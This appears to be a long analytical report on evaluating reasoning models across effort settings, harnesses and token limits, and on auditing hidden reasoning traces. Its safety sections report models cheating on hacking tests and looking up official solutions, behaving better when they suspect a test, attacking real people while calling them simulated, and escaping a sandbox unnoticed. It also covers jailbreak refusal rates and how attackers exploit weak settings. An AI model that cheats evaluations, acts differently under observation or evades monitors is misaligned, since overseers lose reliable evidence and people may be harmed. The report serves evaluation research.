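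In the GameASG-Bench table, Hunyuan 3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra form the frontier. Claude Opus 5 is not on it because Astra had two more successes at less than half the cost. But the table shows each model only at its maximum setting. Opus 5 might do nearly as well at medium effort for far less money, which would put it on the frontier. Testing only at the top setting puts a model at a disadvantage if its last step up adds a lot of cost and little accuracy.

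The slope between two points shows how many extra tokens an improvement takes. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with thinking off and on. The model scored 53.0% with 1,943 tokens and 77.1% with 8,728, so each extra percentage point took about 281 tokens on average. Two measurements don't show where in that range the gains came, but returns usually diminish, so the next percentage point would probably take more than 281 tokens.

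Comparing each model at its best setting, the highest point on its line, exaggerates the result because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 89 tasks at each of five levels. The highest of its five scores would average about 56%, through luck alone. A tester can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

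### Cost per success

Zhang and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 47 games at three effort levels, once per game at each level. The average number of reasoning tokens per game gives a cost per success:

$$\text{tokens per success} = \frac{47 \times \text{mean reasoning tokens}}{\text{successes}}$$

| Effort | Successes | 95% interval | Mean reasoning tokens | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
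| Low | 7 (15%) | 7–28% | 37,699 | 253,000 |
| High | 19 (40%) | 28–55% | 138,232 | 342,000 |
| Max | 18 (38%) | 26–53% | 189,210 | 494,000 |

(The intervals are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, calculated from the published counts.)

Low effort uses the fewest tokens per success but also solves the fewest games. It would suit someone who has many tasks and doesn't mind which ones get done. Someone who needs a particular game solved would care more about the extra successes at higher effort. Going from low to high effort solved 12 more games and used about 4.7 million more tokens, or about 394,000 per extra game.

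Comparing high effort with max effort shows how a single ranking can mislead. High effort had 19 successes and max effort had 18, which is no evidence of a difference, though high effort used 27% fewer reasoning tokens. Max effort passed more of the individual checks on core game mechanics, 86.7% against 82.7%. A reasonable conclusion is that max effort uses more tokens and that the experiment is too small to show whether it produces more working games.

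Another comparison in the same study suggests that individual results change easily. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash at max effort in two coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Each produced 18 successes, but only ten games succeeded in both. The differences may come from chance, the harness or both, and one run per game isn't enough to tell. The model also used 45% fewer output tokens in Codex CLI, so part of its high token count in the first table comes from the harness.

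### The economics of effort across eight models

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest test of effort settings so far. They argue that reasoning effort is a "credence good", something buyers can't judge even after paying for it, like a repair that may not have been necessary. A successful run doesn't show whether a cheaper setting would have worked. To find out, they ran eight models on four benchmarks at most of the levels each model offers.

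| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task at each level | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, competition maths | 30 | 10 | up to 13 points |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 198 | 4 | up to 6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 89 | 1 | up to 11 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to existing software | 44 | 1 | up to 15 points |

The last two benchmarks use agents, and their samples are small. A change of a few points on either says very little.

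The next table gives the percentage correct at the lowest and highest levels tested with reasoning on. The lowest level is low, except for GLM-5.2, whose scale begins at high. The highest is max, except for the GPT and Claude models, where it is extra-high because max was too expensive to test.

| Model | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
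| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.3 → 90.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 54.5 → 43.2 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3 → 95.3 | 56.2 → 69.7 | 54.5 → 72.7 |

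Scores rose with higher effort in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The software results are the least certain, partly because the benchmark counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, even if the solution works. That rule is more likely to affect high-effort runs.

The "corrected" SWE-Bench Pro fixes a flaw in the original, whose files include each project's history and so can contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. Its score on the original version rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra-high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both levels. The intervals are wide, but most of the apparent gain from effort may have come from looking up the answer more often.

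#### Settings that are out of order

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench with thinking off (the "none" setting), the same as at extra-high effort and 18 points above low. This is probably because "none" still ran at high effort. The researchers set an effort level only for the other settings, and Sonnet 5 defaults to high. Without a separate reasoning trace, the model could still write out its steps in its visible output and make many tool calls.

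Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at the low setting, and averaged 21.5 calls rather than 5.4.

#### Lost tasks and extra costs

Sun and colleagues stress that models often fail at higher effort on tasks they solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Chance alone can produce such reversals. If a model has an even chance of solving a task at both levels, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. The researchers checked their result against DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs each, and report that reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. The reversals therefore show that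 a single run is unreliable, not that more reasoning makes answers worse.

The evidence that higher effort raises cost is stronger. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at extra-high, as the average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The largest cost increase on such tasks, across all models and benchmarks, was 42-fold. On DeepSWE, costs rose with each step up in effort for all five models tested. Input tokens made up 69–91% of the bill there, so most of the extra cost came from longer runs rather than the reasoning itself.

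#### Whether models can choose their own effort

Sun and colleagues also tested a router like the one in HRBench. Each model read a task description and chose the lowest level it predicted would solve the task. This was not consistently better than choosing levels at random. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Kimi K3's choices and random choices both had a 79.5% success rate, and Kimi K3's cost 3.1% less.

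The test was fairly demanding, because the models chose at a low effort level and before seeing any files. It doesn't rule out adaptive thinking, which can respond to what the model finds while working. The study also compares these choices with an ideal selector that always picks the cheapest successful run. That comparison exaggerates the possible gain from choosing better, because the ideal selector also benefits from every lucky run.

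A simpler policy, "naïve laddering", worked better. It starts at the lowest level and retries at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest level, it saved a median of 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it raised success rates for all eight models but cut costs for only four.

Laddering's success rate could not be lower than the highest level's, because a task counts as solved if either run solved it. Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to make a fairer comparison, with other policies that allow two attempts. The table shows three of the five models.

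| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high, then extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, laddering cost 37% less than two attempts at extra-high effort, and its solve rate was about 3 percentage points lower, which is a good trade for many users. A cheap setting can still be expensive per solved task. For Luna, two low-effort attempts cost about $1.04 per solved task, against $0.54 for laddering, because low effort almost never worked. All of these policies need a reliable way to check the answer, which many real tasks lack.

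### Separating effort from the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six effort settings in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

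| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

How much effort helps GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark depends on the harness. Raising effort from low to max added 45 points in the standard harness but less than one point in the adapter. At low effort, switching from the standard harness to the adapter added 80 points.

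Max was also the cheapest setting in both harnesses, so a cost-accuracy curve for these results would show cost falling as effort rises, the reverse of the usual pattern. A plausible reason is that a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer actions, and each action adds to the cost.

The "none" row is puzzling because UK AISI reports that OpenAI's service rejects "none" for this model. If ARC Prize left the field out instead, the model would have run at its default, medium. The "none" and "medium" rows are close in score and cost in the standard harness, which fits that explanation, but they are further apart in the adapter.

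OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, arguing that discarding the reasoning and cutting off old parts of the conversation helped explain why GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn over time. ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Each side has a point, since the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter is closer to how customers use them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

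Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column. Only the first figure comes from the standard harness, in which GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but over a third of the apparent gain comes from the change of harness.

The choice of harness could also change a ranking. ARC Prize lists two models from November 2026, GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming a harness. They are about 2 points apart, while GPT-6 Astra's best scores in the two harnesses differ by 37 points, so we can't tell from the list alone which of the newer models would lead in the standard harness.

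### What to report with a score

A reader needs eight pieces of information to interpret a score from a model with several settings:

- **Version:** the exact model and the date of the test. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, so token counts for GPT-6 Astra don't carry over to them.
- **Setting:** the effort level and mode, and whether the tester set them or left the default.
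- **Actual tokens:** measured input, reasoning and answer tokens, not the budget requested.
- **Cost:** the average bill per task, including failures, with the date of the prices and the running time.
- **Limits:** caps on output, turns, time and money.
- **Harness:** its name and version, the tools it offers, and what it keeps between requests.
- **Attempts:** the number of runs per task and how the tester combined them. A model with an even chance on each attempt scores 50% on average, but 94% if one success in four attempts is enough.
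- **Uncertainty:** an interval based on the number of separate tasks. Moon's 150 calls per setting covered only 30 problems, so his intervals resample whole problems and keep the five calls for each one together.

Limits are easy to overlook and can affect results as much as effort does. When Zhang and colleagues cut the turn limit for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 120 to 30 at max effort, its successes fell from 18 to 7 out of 47 runs, matching the number at low effort with the full limit. Only ten runs finished within 30 turns. Counting only those ten would give a success rate of 70%, higher than the 38% with the full limit, so a report also has to include unfinished runs.

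A short statement of the high-effort result in GameASG-Bench could read: "DeepSeek-V4-Flash, high effort, Claude Code 2.1.206 with full tool access and a nominal limit of 120 turns; one run per task; 19 of 47 successes (95% interval 28–55%); 138,232 reasoning tokens per task." This statement lacks a price because Zhang and colleagues give dollar costs only at maximum effort, so a buyer can't tell from their results how much money the high setting would save.

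## How to test the safety of a model with several settings

A safety tester can't pick one point on a cost-accuracy curve the way a buyer can, because other people will choose the setting, including some who want the model to do harm.

Which settings to test depends on what the test is for. A test for dangerous capability, such as whether a model can break into a company's network, measures what the model can do at its strongest available setting. A test of ordinary behaviour, such as whether the model is honest or refuses harmful requests, has to cover the settings people use. These include the default, which many users never change, and the lowest, which appeals to people trying to save money.

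### The range to cover

The table shows the range for five models, according to UK AISI.

| Model | Lowest | Default | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low | medium | max |
| GPT-6 Sol | none | medium | max |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | medium | max |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | short notes between tool calls | high | max |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none | medium | high |

The two OpenAI models also have pro mode, so their strongest configuration may be max effort in pro mode.

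The highest setting doesn't always perform best, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally listed max as Fable 5's best effort level on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, but Anthropic corrected this to high two days later. Capability testers should therefore try several of the upper levels and report the best result. This tends to overstate a model's ability, but when testing for danger it is more cautious to overstate ability than to understate it.

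Testing several settings takes many requests when failures are rare. Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful requests that a tester sends at medium effort. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). These tests also don't directly measure the failure rate at low effort. Getting the same assurance at five effort levels takes 1,500 requests.

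### What a single refusal rate can hide

OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. One number per model can't show how refusals vary with effort. A model would score 91.5% if it refused that share of requests at every level, or if it refused 98% at max and 85% at low and half the tests used each level.

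The difference matters because an attacker can choose the level and try again. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets past the model would be

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\% \text{ at max}, \qquad 1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\% \text{ at low}.$$

The weakest setting matters more than the average, even though real attempts are not independent and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker.

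The least safe setting isn't obvious in advance. More reasoning gives a model more chance to notice that a request is harmful, but also to find an excuse for complying. Gema and colleagues' results on models being turned off moved in opposite directions for Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 as reasoning increased, so a tester can't assume that one model's pattern holds for another.

Effort is also not the only setting that affects safety:

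- **Safeguards:** Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).
- **System prompt:** Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai improved its handling of harmful requests.
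- **Account:** OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

A refusal rate for "Mythos 5.1 at high effort" is therefore incomplete unless the tester also gives the system prompt and the safeguards.

Refusals complicate capability tests as well. The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes an experiment in which UK AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of its runs. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts it made succeeded without setting off an alarm. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure is closer to what the model can do once someone has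 got past its refusals, and the 16% figure is closer to what it does when asked.

### Token limits can hide a capability

A high effort setting doesn't help much if the test ends too early. Effort influences how much a model writes at each step, while the test's token limit determines how long the model can keep working.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular that used much larger token limits than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used software that compressed the history to fit the model's context window. About 8% of its tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

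Each time the token limit doubled, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, a tester who stopped at 10 million would measure about 17% and might place the model below a danger threshold that it could cross with more tokens.

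UK AISI and Irregular also found that cost per success first falls and then rises as the limit grows. With a very low limit, the model rarely finishes, and with a very high one, money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to test when money is short. Testing only there can understate what a model can do, because a well-funded attacker might accept a higher cost per success. The results cover only hacking tasks, and AISI notes that other evaluators' results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software work.

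Some testers do publish their token limit. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in one of ten attempts within 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. That limit gave Kimi K3 plenty of tokens to work with. AISI gave models only 2.5 million tokens per attempt on a set of 70 narrower hacking tasks, so a failure there is weaker evidence that a model can't do the task.

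### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. This one imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in its earlier ranges, UK AISI did not plant a way in. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login credentials. It had to recover, without human help, the scrambled password of the administrator account for the research part of the network.

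| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

(An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.)

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence, though the 95% Wilson interval still runs from 76% to 100%. The cost makes the result more useful, because it shows that money would hardly limit an attacker who had this model without its safeguards. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median is a better guide to the typical time and cost.

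GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its successful runs would have failed under the 50-million-token limit from UK AISI's earlier study, unless the model had found a shorter route. A tester using that limit could have reported a success rate of 50% or less for the same model on the same network.

The conditions of the test affect how far the result carries over to real networks:

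| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| UK AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Shows capability, not what public users can get |
| No security team watched or responded | Easier than a well-defended live network |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal services | Easier than UK AISI intended |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off | Easier |
| The models had no internet access | Probably harder |
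| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way |

The most important of these is the router error, which meant the models started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore better evidence that they can move through a hardened network than that they can get into one from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

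Thesis9 gives neither the effort setting nor the token limit for these runs. This hardly changes the conclusion for the two Astra models, since their success rate was already perfect, although a better setting might have lowered the cost. It matters a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol, because UK AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Without the setting and the limit, a reader can't tell how much of the gap between zero and twelve comes from the model.

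### What reasoning adds to a score

A score shows whether a model succeeded, and the reasoning trace can help explain why. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on the courier bonus task in Argo-Bench, and its trace shows that it did careful statistics for the wrong goal. From the score alone, a reader could mistake this for inability. In a test for dangerous capability, a misunderstanding like the model's could make it look safer than it is.

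Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more capable. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

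Testers need to look for cheating at each effort level. In Sun and colleagues' software tests, a tester who checked only the low-effort runs would have greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official solution.

The reasoning is useful for this but often incomplete. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used another language model to review both the reasoning and the actions in its hacking tests. Every model checked had tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating step, because adaptive thinking let it skip reasoning then. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

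Asking the models afterwards didn't solve this, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI suggests that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. A tester therefore needs to check the record of actions even when the reasoning shows no sign of cheating.

### When a model suspects a test

Reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

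This makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios, the model's output mentions that the scenario may be a test in 960 of them, and the model misbehaves in 10, or 1% overall. If all 10 came from the 40 runs without such a mention, the model misbehaved in 25% of those runs. The 25% rate might be the better guide to real use, where there are presumably fewer signs of a test.

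A tester who can read the reasoning can at least make this split, but 40 runs are not many. Even if the model behaved well in all of them, its true rate of misbehaviour without suspicion could be about 7%. The 40 scenarios may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being simpler or more realistic.

The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed what the model did, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a stricter measure that Anthropic used in its own audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for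 Claude Opus 5.5. The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often suspicion matters.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. This is a fair criticism, because a model that notices a test and behaves the same anyway is much less worrying than one that improves only while it is being watched. Anthropic's own guidelines for Claude allow it to point out a suspected test but encourage it to behave as if the consequences may be real.

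Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

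Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the reasoning describes the situation as a possible test, since that may be why the model behaved well. A better check is to run more and less realistic versions of the same scenario and compare what the model does.

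This comparison has to keep the effort setting fixed. At low effort a model may write little or no reasoning, so it can voice suspicion in fewer runs even if it is just as likely to recognise a test. If a model voiced suspicion in 96% of runs at high effort and 30% at low effort, a tester couldn't conclude that the low-effort results were more trustworthy.

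## What users and outside auditors can see of the reasoning

Only someone who can read a model's reasoning can check it for signs of cheating or test awareness. Outsiders may see the full trace, a summary of it, a count of its tokens, or nothing. Customers of the leading American companies mostly get a summary or a token count.

### What each company provides

| Models | By default | If the developer asks |
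|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | Token count | Summary |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models | Total output tokens, including reasoning | Summary |
| Gemini 3 models | Token count | Summary |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking on | Full trace | – |
| Mistral Small at high effort | Full trace | – |
| gpt-oss, under OpenAI's suggested convention | Full trace | No trace |

OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. Developers can request a summary, but they may have to verify their organization first for the newest models.

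Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw trace either. On its newer models, the reasoning field comes back empty unless the developer turns on summaries. Another setting, still in beta, returns only progress updates, short notes that Claude writes between tool calls for the person watching an agent. Claude writes fewer of these at higher effort, so that person may see less when the agent is reasoning more. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer when asked.

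Google offers reasoning summaries on both free and paid tiers. They are off by default, according to *Gemini 생각*, the Korean version of a Google developer guide. Even when they are on, a simple request may produce too little reasoning to summarize.

All three companies can return an encrypted copy of the trace, which the developer sends back with later requests so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. The developer may therefore store the whole trace without being able to read it.

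End users see only what the developer's product shows them. Someone using an airline's chatbot may see no summary or token count, just a pause before the answer.

Outside testers have few published ways to get full reasoning traces. Anthropic told developers to contact its sales team in the "rare cases" where they needed full traces from its Claude 4 models. Government testers such as UK AISI examine models' reasoning, presumably under private agreements.

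Users can see much more of the reasoning of open-weight models. DeepSeek's documentation page *Thinking Mode* describes a separate field that contains the chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't return the raw trace for its own hosted models, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends returning it for gpt-oss unless the developer opts out. Mistral AI hosts the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and returns its thinking at every effort level. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can see the whole trace regardless of these policies, because their computer produces every token.

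### Reasons for hiding the trace

One commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning traces is that a competitor can train its own model on them, a form of distillation. OpenAI's service discards earlier reasoning if a developer switches to a less capable model or another organization partway through a conversation, and the company describes this as a safeguard against distillation.

The concern that competitors could train their models on visible traces is realistic. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on several kinds of worked solution, and three of them did best with DeepSeek-R1's raw traces. Hiding the trace but showing a summary gives only partial protection, because summaries of those traces also made better training material than correct solutions written by a program. DeepSeek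 instead told users of an earlier model that they could "view, display, and distill" the trace, but it has less to protect because it also publishes its models' weights. Competition is a weak reason to withhold traces from an auditor who has agreed to keep them secret.

Companies also cite safety. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives it as the reason for showing only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning, and Anthropic says its summaries prevent misuse. Part of the danger probably arises because these companies choose not to apply some of their training to the reasoning trace, so the trace may contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer. Showing the trace to customers would put pressure on the companies to apply that training to the trace as well, which could make it less useful for monitoring.

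A provider could hide only the harmful parts of the reasoning instead of all of it. Anthropic's service can already replace unsafe portions with encrypted blocks. Withholding everything is more cautious, because a filter would miss some harmful passages, but it also hides a great deal of harmless text.

Readability is a good reason to offer a summary of the reasoning but not to withhold the original, because users can ignore text they don't want to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on maths questions, which few people would want to read.

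Anthropic's main argument for leaving out even the summary is that the answer starts to appear sooner if the server doesn't have to send the reasoning text first. The omission is reasonable for a product that never displays reasoning, and developers can reverse it with one setting.

### What a summary can lose

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but which ideas are key depends on the reader. A programmer may want the main approach, while an auditor looking for cheating may care most about a single aside. If a model wrote that it would search for the official solution, and the summary contained only "reviewed available resources", the auditor would miss the most important sentence in the trace.

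A summary can also make reasoning look better than it was. Felder and colleagues show a trace for a problem about Betty, who needs $100 for a wallet. She has half of it, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents. The model works out that she needs $5 more, then goes over the problem several times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the study's summaries, described the model as having "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". One of those methods puts the same amounts into an equation, so it would repeat any misreading of the problem. The summary also omits a doubt in the trace about whether to count gifts that Betty may not have received yet.

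A summary may sometimes add material that wasn't in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample request for the capital of France at low effort. The answer is six words long, but the summary is over 70 and includes the thought that a hint of the city's charm might be nice. Without the reasoning trace, a reader can't tell whether the model considered this or the summarizer embellished a much shorter thought.

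At Anthropic, a different model from the one the customer chose summarizes the reasoning. According to Anthropic's Claude 4 documentation on Amazon's cloud service, the summarizer's prompt can change. Two summaries of identical reasoning could therefore differ if they were written months apart, which is a problem for anyone using summaries to track changes in a model's behaviour.

The length of a summary also doesn't reliably show how long the trace is. Google's thinking levels and budgets apply to the raw reasoning, so a short summary may come from a very long trace.

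### Paying for hidden tokens

Customers pay for the whole reasoning trace, including the parts they can't see. An answer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and writes a 300-token answer. OpenAI bills about 3,300 output tokens, so about 91% of the output charge is for text the customer can't inspect. If OpenAI reported 4,000 reasoning tokens by mistake, the output charge would rise by 30% and the answer would look the same.

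A dishonest provider could overcharge users by reporting more reasoning tokens than the model produced, or by padding the trace with cheap filler and billing for it. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "token count inflation" but presents no evidence that any provider has done it.

### How CoIn audits a hidden trace

CoIn is a proposed system that lets a trusted auditor check a bill without reading the full trace. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text, and on hashes, which are short codes that change if the data behind them changes. The audit works as follows:

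1. The provider splits the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It computes an embedding for each token and each block, using a model the auditor has chosen. A token's own embedding, joined to that of its block, forms its fingerprint.
2. The provider hashes every fingerprint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one code is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final code is its root. The provider gives the root to the auditor, which commits it to that set of tokens.
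3. A customer who doubts a bill requests an audit. The first round covers 30% of the blocks, chosen at random, and 10% of the tokens in each.
4. For each sampled token, the provider hands over the fingerprint and the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. With 4,096 tokens, that takes 12 hashes. If the result matches the original root, the token was in the committed set.
5. Two small neural networks look for padding. One scores whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores whether the block is relevant to the answer.
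6. If the scores are too low, the audit moves on to another block. It ends when the trace passes or there are no blocks left. If the trace never passes, the auditor flags it, and the customer can ask the provider to reveal the original text.

The hashes detect when a provider claims tokens it can't produce, and the relevance scores are meant to detect when it has inserted real but useless tokens. Sun and colleagues tested the scores by adding padding to traces from DeepSeek-R1.

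| Padding | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens forged | 40.1% |
| Three times the real trace, tokens reused from the same exchange | about 84.3% |
| Three times the real trace, reasoning taken from other questions | about 93.1% |
| Three times the real trace, average | 94.7% |

The 94.7% detection rate applies to a provider that turns a 3,000-token trace into a 12,000-token one. A provider that added only 300 tokens, or 10%, would usually go undetected on any one response. Sun and colleagues argue that small inflation gives a provider less reason to cheat, but 10% of a large company's revenue from reasoning tokens would still be a lot of money.

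The experiments did not test padding that a cheap model had newly written about the customer's question, which might be much harder to detect. CoIn also can't be used to determine whether a long trace was necessary. If a model really checked x = −2 three times, its trace would pass, and the customer would pay for all three checks.

#### False alarms and disclosure

A genuine trace can also fail the check, because real reasoning contains digressions. The network that compares blocks with the answer wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks. Another language model's assessment of the text of rejected genuine blocks matched the rejection in 36.7% of cases.

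False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 audited responses are heavily padded, and the full audit wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It would catch about 9 of the padded responses and flag 99 honest ones, so about 11 in 12 flags would be wrong. Each false alarm could require the provider to disclose a trace it wanted to keep secret.

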